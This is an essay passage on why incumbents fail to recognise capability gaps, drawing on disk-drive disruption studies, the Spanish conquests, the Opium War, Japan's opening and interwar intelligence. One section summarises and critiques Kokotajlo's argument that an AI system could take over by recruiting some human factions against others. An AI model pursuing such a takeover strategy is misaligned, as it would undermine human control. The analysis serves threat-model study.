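The threat comes from different rates of growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small drive holds one sixth of what mainstream customers need. Its capacity grows by 50% a year and their needs by 20%, so the ratio of capacity to needs rises by 25% a year, and the drive meets their needs after about eight years. Until then, an incumbent that asks whether the small drive is good enough for its customers will correctly conclude that it isn't. By the time it is, the entrants will have had eight years of practice at making small drives.

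Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), defines a disruptive technology as one that changes the measures on which firms compete. In disk drives, size became one of those measures once capacity exceeded what a group of customers needed. Danneels also points out that many incumbents had built working prototypes of the smaller drives. Control Data made 8-inch drives but sold nearly all of them to its existing mainframe customers. He thinks such firms lacked the skill to find and serve new customers. Christensen mostly blamed the way firms allocate money, which favours projects that existing customers want. On either account, the engineers had seen the technology, and any misjudgment was about the market.

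### Changes that make skills worthless

Another explanation does not involve perception. In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson classified major technological changes by their effect on what established firms could already do. They defined a competence-destroying change as one that requires "new skills, abilities and knowledge" and a competence-enhancing change as one that builds on existing know-how (quoted in Rothaermel and Hill, *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, 2005). They found that new firms introduced the competence-destroying changes and existing firms introduced the competence-enhancing ones.

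Christensen disagreed about the main danger to incumbents. Established disk-drive makers had led their industry through several competence-destroying changes, often at great cost, when their existing customers needed the result. If he is right, incumbents can survive losing their skills more easily than losing touch with future customers.

Rothaermel and Hill studied four industries over 26 years and found that the outcome also depended on what a firm needed to sell the new product. When anyone could buy those things on the open market, established firms as a group tended to suffer. Electronic calculators, for example, needed no repair service and sold through ordinary office suppliers, so the makers of mechanical calculators had nothing left to offer. When selling the product required specialized assets that established firms already held, those firms tended to do better than before, even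 though their technical skills had lost their value. Drug companies kept their position after biotechnology arrived partly because the new firms needed their sales networks.

A maker of mechanical calculators could have understood electronic ones perfectly and still gone out of business. Its failure would then belong with the cases where no effective response existed. A competence-destroying change is also easier to notice than an architectural one, since a firm soon discovers that it lacks the skills.

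### Testing the theory of disruption

The details of Christensen's account of disk drives have not held up well. McKendrick, Doner and Haggard, whose work Danneels reviews, found that only the move to 5.25-inch drives clearly fitted the pattern of entrants winning and incumbents failing. King and Tucci found that firms with more experience of earlier drives were more likely to enter new markets and less likely to leave the industry, though they did not test whether the leaders lost their lead. *The innovator's dilemma?*, a thesis on the same industry, re-examined 1986 to 1988 using Christensen's data source and found no support for his model.

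The failure rate of the old firms is less striking when compared with that of the new ones. Of the seventeen firms that made disk drives in 1976, all but IBM (94%) had failed or sold out by 1995. Of the 129 firms that entered in the meantime, 109 (84%) also failed, even though they had been in the industry for less time.

Henry Chesbrough compared the disk drive industry across countries and found that, over the same generations of drives, incumbents lost their lead in the United States but kept it in Japan, where engineers changed employers less often and start-ups had less access to venture capital. If judging small drives by the wrong measure was enough to ruin a firm, the Japanese firms must have judged them better, or had more time to correct the mistake because there were fewer start-ups to exploit it.

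Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory more broadly in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each of the 77 examples in two books by Christensen, the second written with Michael Raynor, and asked about four elements of the theory. To avoid influencing the answers, they did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of the conversation.

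| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts doubted it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements exceeded what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) had all four elements. Sixty lacked the second element, so at most 17 could have had all four. When asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, one expert wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death".

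Christensen and Raynor had chosen these examples themselves. Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, avoided that selection by studying all 36 technologies in seven markets. They counted a technology as new only if it rested on a different scientific principle. The theory describes entrants whose technology starts out worse than the old one on the main measure. Such entrants accounted for 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook the old one on that measure, and for 25% of the cases in which a firm using the new technology overtook the market leader. Incumbents were more likely than entrants to bring about these reversals. But the study does not count changes of architecture as new technologies, so it does not test what Henderson and Clark found at Kasper.

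Danneels raised a more basic objection, that Christensen gave no clear criteria for telling in advance which technologies will be disruptive and studied only ones that had succeeded. Most technologies that start out worse presumably stay worse, and his case studies leave those out. Christensen recommended plotting what a technology can do against what customers will demand, but Danneels pointed out that this requires forecasting both, often with little data. For a car, there are more than a dozen measures to plot.

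Some of Christensen's predictions show how hard it is to tell a real threat from a false alarm. He and Joseph Bower warned that drive makers were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive just as they had ignored earlier sizes. When Gary Marks, a vice-president at Conner, publicly disagreed, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". According to King and Baatartogtokh, Marks was right, because the larger formats went on to dominate and manufacturers stopped making 1.8-inch drives. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor also expected ultrasound to displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray imaging improved so much that ultrasound became confined to specialized uses such as prenatal care.

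Defenders of the theory have answered some of these criticisms. Christensen argued that statistical studies use measures too blunt to detect disruption and that detailed case histories support him, so King and Baatartogtokh examined those histories. In Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, Raynor accused another critic, the historian Jill Lepore, of confusing the methods used to build the theory with those used to test it. He has a point, because a theory built from hand-picked cases can still be true, but it needs to be tested on other cases, as Sood and Tellis did. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, one of three respondents in *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (2016), objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few to judge 77 industries. If the missing elements are further requirements, adding them could not raise the number of cases that fit above seven. His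 objection about the number of experts is stronger, because with about one per case, any single verdict could be wrong. Random errors would not turn 9% into a majority, but a bias shared by academic experts might raise or lower the figure considerably.

### What remains of the claim about perception

None of the four elements measures whether managers misjudged the newcomer, so 9% is not an estimate of how often incumbents do so. Many of the 77 firms had other troubles. American steelmakers had agreed to pension and health-care costs they could not support once trade barriers fell. An airline expert said the obstacles to copying low-cost carriers were structural, because it would have required different aircraft, new workers and new airports. Another expert, who had studied how firms choose, thought managers choose well on average.

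King and Baatartogtokh nevertheless kept the theory as a warning against short-sightedness, because their experts described real misjudgments. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. Xerox seems to have misunderstood the value of Canon's dry toner, which made copiers cheaper to service and less trouble for customers. These cases resemble Kasper's in that people who knew a product well judged a new version by what had mattered in the old one, and so overlooked an advantage they had the expertise to understand. There is good evidence that this happens, but nobody has counted how often, and the evidence does not show that it usually brings incumbents down.

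Sood and Tellis found that new technologies almost always introduce a new measure of performance. In computer monitors, where the main measure was resolution, liquid-crystal displays added compactness and plasma added screen size. If nearly every new technology is better at something the incumbent does not measure, the incumbent learns little about whether one is dangerous from finding such an advantage.

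Kasper had more specific evidence from its own customers. They had bought machines with a proximity mode and hardly ever used it, but proximity printing became widespread when Canon's aligner came out. An engineer who knew nothing about gap mechanisms could have learned from those customers that the two machines were different.

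## Societies that had nothing to compare the newcomer with

Kasper's engineers judged Canon's aligner by comparing it with their own, a machine of the same kind. In 1532 the Inca ruler Atahualpa had to judge men who had arrived by sea with horses, steel swords and guns, and his court had never dealt with anything like them.

### Cajamarca, 1532

Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar when a Spanish expedition under Francisco Pizarro marched inland to find him. The expedition had 62 horsemen and 102 foot soldiers, according to *Reports on the Discovery of Peru* by Francisco de Xeres (Pizarro's secretary), Astete and colleagues. The Spaniards estimated Atahualpa's army outside the town of Cajamarca at 30,000 to 40,000 men, roughly 200 for each of their own.

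Atahualpa knew how few Spaniards had come. Pedro Pizarro's *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru* describes two visits to them by an Inca nobleman. On the first he came disguised, with a basket of fruit, and the commander's brother Hernando threw him to the ground and kicked him. On the second he came openly with gifts, tested the Spaniards' strength one by one, and asked them to draw their swords. He counted about 190 men, some 90 of them mounted. He told Atahualpa that they were frightened robbers riding large sheep and would run when they saw the Inca army.

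The "sheep" he meant were llamas, the nearest animal he knew. A llama can carry a pack but not a grown man, so comparing horses to llamas gave no idea of what a cavalry charge was like. According to the chronicler Guaman Poma, quoted in PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, some Peruvians saw the horses eating maize and took them for a kind of human being.

The nobleman's count was close, and if anything too high. It misled Atahualpa because numbers measure strength only when the fighters are comparable. For 164 Spaniards to match 30,000 Inca soldiers, each would have to be about 33,000 times as effective as his opponent under Lanchester's square law, and 183 times as effective even under the linear law. By that measure Atahualpa was safe, but the Spaniards never had to fight the 30,000. On 16 November he entered the walled square of Cajamarca with five or six thousand attendants, who carried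 only slings and small darts under their shirts, according to Hernando Pizarro's *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*. The Spaniards rushed out of the surrounding buildings, seized him, and killed some 2,000 people in about half an hour. Xeres records no Spanish deaths, only a cut on the commander's hand and a slightly wounded horse.

Atahualpa's side had better evidence of Spanish strength than the number of men. A Peruvian messenger sent by the Spaniards told Atahualpa's uncle that the horses ran like the wind, that the swords could cut a man in two, and that the guns killed at a distance. The Incas answered that the Christians were few, that the horses carried no weapons, and that there were only two cannon, which was correct. The day before the ambush, a Spanish horseman charged near some of Atahualpa's soldiers, who ran. Atahualpa took their flight as a lapse of discipline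 and had them executed, but it was also the first time he had seen what a horse did to infantry.

Some people on the coast had already recognized how dangerous the Spaniards were. The chief of Tumbes surrendered after watching Spanish cavalry climb towards his hiding place, because he saw that he could not escape them. But another coastal chief told Atahualpa that the Spaniards were no good at war and that he had killed three of them and a horse. Atahualpa had conflicting reports and believed this one because it fitted the small number of Spaniards.

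He changed his mind only after he was captured. He told his captors that the coastal chief and one of his own captains had deceived him. He said the captain had assured him that 200 men could defeat all of his captors.

All of these accounts come from the winning side. Xeres wrote on his commander's orders, and portraying the enemy as contemptuous made the victory look more miraculous. Atahualpa spoke through interpreters, as a captive with good reason to flatter the Spaniards and blame advisers who were already dead. Pedro Pizarro wrote nearly forty years later and could have read Xeres, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Atahualpa's actions are better evidence than his reported words. He left the mountain passes undefended, though both Hernando and Pedro Pizarro thought he could easily have stopped the Spaniards there. He also entered the square with a lightly armed escort.

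Atahualpa may have left the passes open as a trap. In Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru*, a prisoner says under torture that Atahualpa knew how few the Spaniards were and was luring them in. Such testimony is unreliable. Clements Markham, who translated Xeres, noted that Hernando Pizarro mentions using torture three times in his letter and was told lies each time. But Pedro Pizarro also reports that Atahualpa sent 20,000 men with ropes to catch the Spaniards as they fled. Even if Atahualpa did set a trap, he still misjudged the Spaniards, because the trap would work only if they were as weak as he thought. He had time to mount an effective defense in the passes, so he failed because he did not recognize the gap.

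### Mexico and the story of the white gods

Hernán Cortés had conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, eleven years earlier. Contrary to the familiar account, the Aztecs probably did not take him for the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east as promised. If they had, they would have overestimated the newcomers, which is the opposite of Atahualpa's mistake.

In *Burying the White Gods*, Townsend (2003) traces the story that the Aztecs took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl to people writing decades later. Cortés's letters are the only surviving documents that an eyewitness certainly wrote at the time, and he never claims in them that anyone took him for a god. One of the first printed claims came in 1552 from his chaplain, who had never crossed the Atlantic. Quetzalcoatl was not especially prominent in Tenochtitlan, and the one city where he was, Cholula, mounted a concerted attack on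 Cortés. Townsend cites Susan Gillespie's study of every sixteenth-century text that mentions the god, which found that the full story did not exist until the 1560s.

The Aztecs called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". The word could also mean a powerful being or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony, and the Aztecs had no ready name for people from outside their known world. The Aztec students who helped compile the best-known account of the Spaniards' arrival, in the 1550s, were sons and grandsons of priests and nobles. Townsend suggests that they wanted to show that their families had read the omens, so that the priests would not seem to have been caught unawares.

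She argues that the ruler, Moctezuma, gathered intelligence competently. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, and he sent painters to record the numbers of men, boats and "deer", as the Aztecs called horses. He asked priests and sages to search their libraries for any mention of such people. They found nothing, but one man warned that the Spaniards were scouts and that more would follow.

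On this reading, Moctezuma recognized the gap within months. He let Cortés into the city because he knew that the Spaniards won in the open field, and because heavy losses in a battle near his capital would have encouraged his subjects to revolt. His warriors also learned quickly. They made longer spears to use against the horses, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and sank a captured cannon in the lake because they could not use it.

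The case that the Aztecs did not take the Spaniards for gods is stronger than the case that Moctezuma saw the gap early. Townsend reconstructs his reasons from his actions and from Spanish chroniclers. She also takes the phrase "we are not their match" as a sign of early realism, although it first appears in the part of the Aztec account that she elsewhere treats as largely invented. If she is right about him, Mexico is a case where the incumbent saw the gap but had no good response.

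### Why the empires fell

How much any ruler's judgment mattered depends on what defeated these empires, which historians still dispute.

Townsend's main explanation for the conquest is technology, including ships and printing as well as weapons. In the campaign to retake Tenochtitlan, Cortés fought for several weeks before he lost a man. Ships brought him reinforcements, and by April 1521 he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 other foot soldiers. But his men were vulnerable in confined places. When they fled the city in 1520, the Aztecs killed 400 to 600 of them on the causeways.

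Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have lost without native allies. She thinks they won those allies through their technology, because their cavalry burned houses in towns that resisted but not in towns that submitted. Many allies left after one Spanish defeat, and Cortés wrote that they came back when a ship arrived with powder and crossbows.

Smallpox is the main rival explanation. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* states that the disease left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves. Townsend replies that it struck Cortés's allies as well. Smallpox reached central Mexico only in 1520, after Cortés had entered the capital and made his most important alliance, so it cannot explain how he got that far.

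In Peru the epidemic came before the conquest and killed Atahualpa's father, Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought over the empire. Pedro Pizarro thought that the Spaniards could not have won if Huayna Capac had been alive, and that without the civil war they would have needed a thousand men when they could not have raised five hundred. Disease and civil war can explain why the empire broke apart after Atahualpa's capture, but not why Atahualpa, a victorious general with 30,000 soldiers, walked into an ambush.

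### The conquests as precedents for AI

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used these conquests to argue that an AI system might seize power without godlike abilities, by winning some human factions as allies against others. His third case was Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Each commander had a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the region and quarrelsome colleagues. Kokotajlo thought their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not vastly better.

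He attributed the cunning to experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done in Mexico, while Atahualpa seems to have known nothing about it and did not expect a kidnapping.

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three history books. His best counterexample is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of an epidemic, but Afonso captured ports and did not bring down an empire. Cortés would also have been hopelessly outnumbered even if nine tenths of the Aztecs had died. But a society that has lost most of its people and leaders may be unable to organize any defence, so its strength could fall by far more than its population.

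Two of Kokotajlo's premises are weaker than the disease dispute suggests. If Townsend is right that the Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground, their technological lead was large, and the conquests are weak evidence of what a small lead can do. Kokotajlo also says that Cortés ruled Tenochtitlan through a captive Moctezuma. Townsend, following the historian Francis Brooks, thinks that Cortés did not arrest Moctezuma until about April 1520 and backdated the arrest by five months to strengthen his legal position in Spain. The conquests still support a narrower claim, that a small force with powerful weapons can defeat a much larger society if it finds allies there. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army at the final siege.

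### The First Opium War, 1839 to 1842

Qing China had traded with Europeans for centuries and had far more information about them than the Incas had. Lin Zexu, the commissioner whom the Daoguang emperor sent to Canton in 1839 to end the opium trade, even had foreign newspapers translated. In September of that year he told the emperor that British warships were powerful at sea but too large for China's rivers. He added that British soldiers would be of little use on land because their legs were bound so tightly in cloth that they could barely move them.

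Lin was wrong about the soldiers, but his view of the ships was reasonable, because large sailing warships did need deep water and a favourable wind. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that arrived in late 1840, needed neither. It was 184 feet long but drew only about six feet of water, and it carried two heavy pivot guns and a rocket launcher. In January 1841 one of its rockets blew up a war junk at the mouth of the Pearl River. In March it spent three days steaming through the shallow back channels between Macau and Canton, destroying several forts and nine junks. The following year steamers towed the sailing warships up the Yangtze to Nanjing, where the Qing accepted British terms.

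Officials near the fighting had reason to change their minds well before that. Qishan, who replaced Lin, reported in early 1841 that the forts, guns and troops at Canton could not hold, and agreed to give up Hong Kong and pay six million dollars. The emperor responded by having him brought to Beijing in chains and confiscating his property.

His successor, Yishan, was more careful. His fire-raft attack on the British in May 1841 failed, and British troops took the heights above Canton. He paid them six million dollars to spare the city, then told the emperor that the British had begged for permission to trade and that the payment settled merchants' debts. In July the emperor, thinking the war was nearly over, ordered the coastal provinces to start sending troops home. A month later the British captured Xiamen, and by mid-October they had also taken Dinghai, Zhenhai and Ningbo.

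Officials on Taiwan claimed to have destroyed two British ships, but a Qing inquiry after the war found that the ships had run aground. Company managers can also soften bad news as they report it upward, though few of them risk imprisonment.

Courtiers' reports like these reliably show what the emperor had been told, but they are poor evidence of what happened in a battle. British accounts are also biased. The best-known history of the *Nemesis*, for example, draws on her captain's notes. But the two sides' accounts contradict each other on who held Ningbo, and on such points events support the British version.

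Officials who observed the British directly did learn from it. In a private letter to a friend in 1842, Lin wrote that British guns outranged Chinese ones and fired much faster, and he asked the friend to keep this secret. Qiying, who negotiated the peace, went aboard the British flagship and reported that China could not control such people by force, and by then the emperor had little choice but to believe him.

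Recognizing the gap earlier would not have given China a steam navy in time, but it might have brought peace on better terms than the final treaty, which required China to pay 21 million dollars, cede Hong Kong and open five ports. This is uncertain, because the British government had also rejected Qishan's terms as too generous to China.

### Japan, 1853 to 1854

The shogun's government had kept most Europeans out of Japan for two centuries, but it required the Dutch traders at Nagasaki to supply a yearly report of foreign news. From 1840, these reports and those of Chinese merchants there described China's war with Britain. Mizuno Tadakuni, the shogun's chief minister, wrote that although the war was foreign, Japan should take it as a warning. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official who had studied Dutch gunnery, blamed China's defeats on outdated artillery, and in 1841 the government had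 him demonstrate Western guns near Edo (now Tokyo).

In 1842 the Dutch passed on rumors that the British might come to Japan next. The Japanese government withdrew its 1825 order to fire on foreign ships and told local officials to give the ships fuel and water instead. The recognition lag was about two years from the first news of the Opium War, and no foreign fleet had yet attacked Japan.

Acting on the lesson took longer. Takashima's rivals had him arrested in 1842. In 1844 the Dutch king wrote to advise the shogun to open the country, and the government declined. In 1852 the Dutch warned that an American squadron would come to demand a treaty, and named its commander, Matthew Perry. The chief minister, Abe Masahiro, showed the warning to a few lords, but many officials suspected that the Dutch wanted a commercial advantage. The government did little to strengthen the defences of Edo Bay.

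Perry arrived in July 1853 with four ships, two of them steamers, and within a week the government had accepted the letter he carried from the American president. Abe sent copies to the lords and asked for their advice. Many wanted to refuse or delay, but few thought Japan could win a war at sea. Within months the government had freed Takashima, lifted its ban on building large ships, and turned to the Dutch for warships. When Perry came back in 1854, the government signed a treaty without a battle.

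News of China's defeat by Britain gave Japan a comparison that China had lacked. Japanese officials could not judge a British steamer from Nagasaki, but they knew China as a much larger country whose armies and learning they had long measured themselves against. They could conclude, without understanding steam engines, that if Britain could beat China, it could probably beat Japan. The Inca could have reasoned the same way without understanding cavalry if news of Tenochtitlan's fall had reached Cajamarca.

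The news was also safer to pass on, because a Dutch trader or a Nagasaki interpreter who reported that the Chinese had lost was not admitting his own defeat, as Qishan had been. It reached Japan more than ten years before Perry did, while the Qing had less than three years between the first naval clash and the treaty.

Other differences helped Japan. Perry delivered a letter and a threat, whereas the British went to war with China. Japan's samurai rulers also had a professional interest in weapons. But not everyone drew the same lesson from China's defeat, since it was possible to blame it on Chinese weakness and expect Japanese warriors to do better. In 1863 the Chōshū domain, in western Japan, began firing on Western ships in the strait of Shimonoseki. It stopped the next year, after a fleet from four countries destroyed its batteries.

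## How intelligence services explain away early signals

The shogun's officials learned of China's defeat from a yearly Dutch report and a few merchants. A modern intelligence service receives thousands of reports, many of them trivial and some false, and cannot investigate each one, so it judges them partly by what it already believes about a rival. That is reasonable, but it can keep the service from noticing a capability gap even when it has plenty of evidence for one.

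### Five weak reports

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. In odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival has made a breakthrough, or odds of 1 to 99. It then receives a report with a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning the report is three times as likely to appear if the breakthrough is real as if it is not. The odds rise to 3 to 99, or about 3%, so an analyst who files the report as probably mistaken has judged it correctly.

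Four more such reports arrive, each independent of the others, and each triples the odds again. The chance rises to 8%, then 21%, 45% and finally 71%, because five triplings turn odds of 1 to 99 into 243 to 99. But if the analyst dismisses every report and goes back to 1% before reading the next, the chance never rises above 3%. A supervisor who reviewed the five decisions separately would find nothing wrong with any of them. The mistake is easy to make when the reports arrive over several years or go to different desks.

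An analyst can also count the same doubt twice. The starting odds already reflect how implausible the breakthrough is, but the analyst may also decide that a source must be unreliable for describing something so implausible. If the analyst then treats each report as only 1.2 times as likely with a real breakthrough as without one, all five reports together raise the chance to just 2.5%.

The multiplication works only for independent reports. If all five repeat one traveller's story, they count as a single report and the chance stays at 3%. Observers who report nothing also provide evidence. Suppose 20 observers could notice the breakthrough, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it if it is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. If five report it and 15 do not, each silence multiplies the odds by 7/9, and together the 15 silences lower the chance from 71% to about 5%.

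### Signals and noise

The usual terms for this problem, "signal" and "noise", come from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. American officials had signals of the coming attack, but they also had evidence pointing to attacks on Siberia and South-East Asia and to sabotage in Hawaii, and the right signals stood out only afterwards.

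Michael Handel later traced this noise to three sources, which Arnold summarises in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* as the enemy, the international environment and the intelligence service itself. An enemy may be deceptive or may not have decided what to do. Admiral Yamamoto began planning the Pearl Harbor attack in January 1941, but the Japanese General Staff resisted the plan until October, so before then nobody could have known that Japan would carry it out. A service creates its own noise through its assumptions about what the rival wants and can do.

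Wohlstetter was writing about an intention, which can change until the last moment. A weapon in service is easier to judge in one respect, because evidence accumulates as it is used. But officials can still doubt evidence that contradicts their assumptions. American estimates had given mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic test. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and President Truman's adviser Sidney Souers at first refused to believe it, and Souers hoped that a reactor had blown up. The evidence soon overcame these doubts, and Truman announced the test less than four weeks after it took place.

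According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Arnold also summarises, people fit new information to what they already believe, and the smaller the change it implies, the less likely they are to notice it. Weak evidence, such as a rise from 1% to 3%, is therefore easy to miss.

### Machine guns in Manchuria

Evidence can also be fairly clear and still fail to change a doctrine. When Russia and Japan went to war in Manchuria in 1904, the major armies of Europe and the United States sent dozens of officers to watch. They saw trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and artillery that fired from out of sight. At Port Arthur the Japanese lost close to 60,000 killed and wounded in about five months of attacks on fortified hills.

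Many observers of the Russo-Japanese War drew the lesson that their own army already taught. Believers in the offensive noted that the Japanese had attacked, accepted the losses and won. They concluded that determined infantry could still advance through machine-gun fire. The French regulations of 1913 stated that the army recognized no law but the offensive. Ian Hamilton, the senior British observer, thought cavalry had been almost useless. Sir John French, a leading British cavalryman, blamed this on the Russian horsemen, who he thought had practised too much shooting on foot. The British cavalry manual of 1907 still ranked the charge above the rifle.

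Japanese victories with heavy casualties could not settle the argument about the offensive, because both sides could have predicted them. Someone who thought firepower was causing more casualties than attackers could sustain would have learned more from the condition of the winning army. After the battle of Mukden in March 1905, the Japanese army was too exhausted to pursue, and most of the Russian army escaped to the north.

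Foreign observers of the Russo-Japanese War did better than their reputation suggests. Germany gave its infantry regiments machine-gun companies in the years after the war and bought more heavy howitzers. There were also good reasons to doubt that a war in France would resemble one supplied by a single railway. The historian Michael Howard argued in 1984 that European commanders understood modern firepower and expected terrible losses, and that they stressed morale because they saw no other way to win. If he is right, they recognized the change but chose a poor response. The British general John French is a clearer case of explaining evidence away, because he treated the failure of mounted troops as a reason for more mounted training.

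### What American intelligence noticed between the wars

In *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), Thomas Mahnken, a professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, examined how well American army and navy intelligence followed military innovation in Japan, Germany and Britain from 1918 to 1941. His nine case studies cover aircraft carriers, amphibious landings, tanks used alongside other arms, air power and missiles.

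*A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003), a book review, reports that the services did better than earlier historians had thought. Talented attachés in Germany, who were on close terms with German officers, obtained some of the country's best-kept secrets. Intelligence from Germany and Britain helped shape the doctrine and organization of American tank forces. Americans who watched Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft.

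American intelligence never thoroughly understood German air doctrine or German work on ballistic and cruise missiles. It also understood little of what was new in the Japanese forces, including an oxygen-fuelled torpedo that far outranged American ones. The services missed some innovations completely, and for others they collected accurate information but did not see why it mattered.

Mahnken found that the services were more inclined to monitor established weapons than to search for new ones. They also paid more attention to small improvements in proven weapons than to technology and doctrine untested in combat. And they recognized an innovation more easily when their own forces were exploring the same field than when those forces had ignored or rejected it. An attaché whose own army is arguing about tanks knows what to ask a German tank officer, and his readers at home know why the answer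 matters. Reports of a discontinuity in a field that nobody at home has explored lack readers who understand their importance.

Nine cases are too few to establish these patterns firmly. It is also hard to separate the effect of the type of innovation from that of the country's openness, since German officers talked to American attachés while Japan kept its secrets. And because all nine cases were real innovations, they cannot show how many worthless foreign ideas the services were right to ignore.

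### The Zero and Chennault's reports

The best-known example of an ignored warning concerns the Japanese navy's Zero fighter. Claire Chennault, a retired American army pilot, went to China in 1937 and within months was directing the Chinese air force's operations against Japan. In the popular story, he told Washington about the Zero and experts replied that such an aircraft was impossible.

That story merges two events that Bergin's *Claire Lee Chennault and the Problem of Intelligence in China* treats separately. In 1939 the Chinese captured an intact Type 97, an older army fighter that the Allies later called the Nate. Chennault had pilots test it against British, American and Russian aircraft and gave American military intelligence a thick dossier. The War Department replied that aeronautical experts thought no aircraft built to those specifications could perform so well. The Zero appeared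 over the Chinese capital, Chungking, the following year, and Chennault took data on it to Washington in late 1940. By his own account, which Bergin largely follows, nobody passed the data on, and American pilots learned what the Zero could do by fighting it a year later.

Other records make that account of what American officers knew hard to accept. On 25 February 1941 the army's Chief of Staff, George Marshall, met his senior air commanders to discuss the defence of Hawaii. According to the minutes, printed in the U.S. Congress' *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*, he warned that Japanese carrier planes "of the Messerschmidt type", with armour and a speed of 322 miles per hour, might suddenly appear. Marshall did not name the Zero or Chennault, and the Zero had no armour. But the speed is close to the Zero's, and no other Japanese carrier fighter was nearly as fast. Whether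 or not it came from Chennault, some version of the information had probably reached the top of the army within a few months of his visit.

In January 1941 the Japanese let the American assistant naval attaché for air sit in the cockpit of a Zero at an exhibition in Tokyo. He reported its weight, its engine power, the design of its landing gear and the alloy in its wings. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a study of American assessments of Japanese air and naval power, reports that some readers accused him of understating the aircraft's weight and overstating its speed, and that American engineers could not see why anyone would build so light a fighter.

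On 20 May 1941 the Chinese shot down a Zero at Chengdu and measured the wreck. The Warbird Forum's *Sussing out the 'Chengdu Zero'* reproduces their data sheet, which gives a top speed of 314 miles per hour, a climb of 3,022 feet per minute and a range of about 1,200 miles with an extra fuel tank. James McHugh, the naval attaché in Chungking, sent drawings to the Navy Department. Chennault received a copy when he returned to China in August and gave it to the War Department. The Warbird Forum says officials there ignored it, but cites no document for this.

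The attaché's and Chennault's figures both came from one wreck, so an official who saw both copies might have mistakenly thought that they confirmed each other. Any error in them would have reached both departments. The tail was wrong, because the crash had destroyed it and the Chinese drew it like the Nate's. Chennault copied that shape onto a blackboard for his pilots in Burma, which probably helped convince them that the army fighters they later met were Zeros.

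At least one American squadron, a navy fighter unit in California commanded by John Thach, took the reports seriously. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Butch O'Hare and the Thach Weave* (1992), Thach recalls receiving an intelligence report from China in the spring of 1941 that described a very fast fighter that climbed more than 5,000 feet per minute and could turn inside any other aircraft. He spent his evenings moving matches around a table until he had a formation in which two pairs of fighters flew some distance apart. When an enemy attacked one pair, the other turned sharply towards the first, which spoiled the attacker's aim and brought him into their sights.

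Thach tested the idea by flying four aircraft at no more than half throttle against four at full power led by Edward "Butch" O'Hare. Whenever O'Hare attacked, he saw the nose of one of the slower aircraft pointing at him. Thach may have misremembered the date, since a navy bulletin he read about the Zero came out only on 22 September 1941. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies* (2014) also describes him working from reports from China that year. On either date, he had the warning before the war and used it, although he remembered a rate of climb about two thirds higher than the Chinese had calculated.

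A captured bomber pilot told the Chinese that the Zero was meant to dive on its enemy, zoom upwards and dive again, not to engage in long aerobatic fights. He was describing how the Japanese preferred to use the aircraft, but from this and other Chinese reports, Major Ronald Boone concluded in July 1941 that it had a wide turning circle. In fact, it was one of the most agile fighters in the world at low speed.

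### "A copy of something"

The doubts about the Zero grew out of a wider belief that Japan could only copy foreign aircraft. Pyke shows that this belief had once been accurate. In 1919 the Japanese navy had 32 aircraft, all of foreign origin, and through the 1920s American attachés toured Japanese factories freely and followed the copying in detail. From the early 1930s Japanese firms designed more and more of their own aircraft. After the invasion of China in 1937 the tours stopped, and observers fell back on press releases, aviation magazines and their conclusions from ten years earlier.

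New evidence did not change the belief that Japan copied foreign aircraft. A good Japanese aircraft could be the work of good Japanese designers or a copy of a good foreign model, so its quality alone was little evidence either way. One report identified a new Japanese bomber, the G3M, as a copy of the German Junkers 86. In July 1939 the naval attaché and both his assistants inspected a G3M for an hour and praised its construction, but thought it was a Heinkel design with Junkers ailerons. It was a Japanese design, and better than the Junkers in every way. The disagreement over which foreign aircraft it copied was evidence that it wasn't a copy, but nobody seems to have considered this.

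Pyke found only one report that drew the right conclusion from a particular aircraft. In 1938, after the Chinese tested the wreck of an A5M, the fighter that preceded the Zero, American officers reported that Japan no longer depended on foreign supplies to build aircraft. Later reports returned to the old view.

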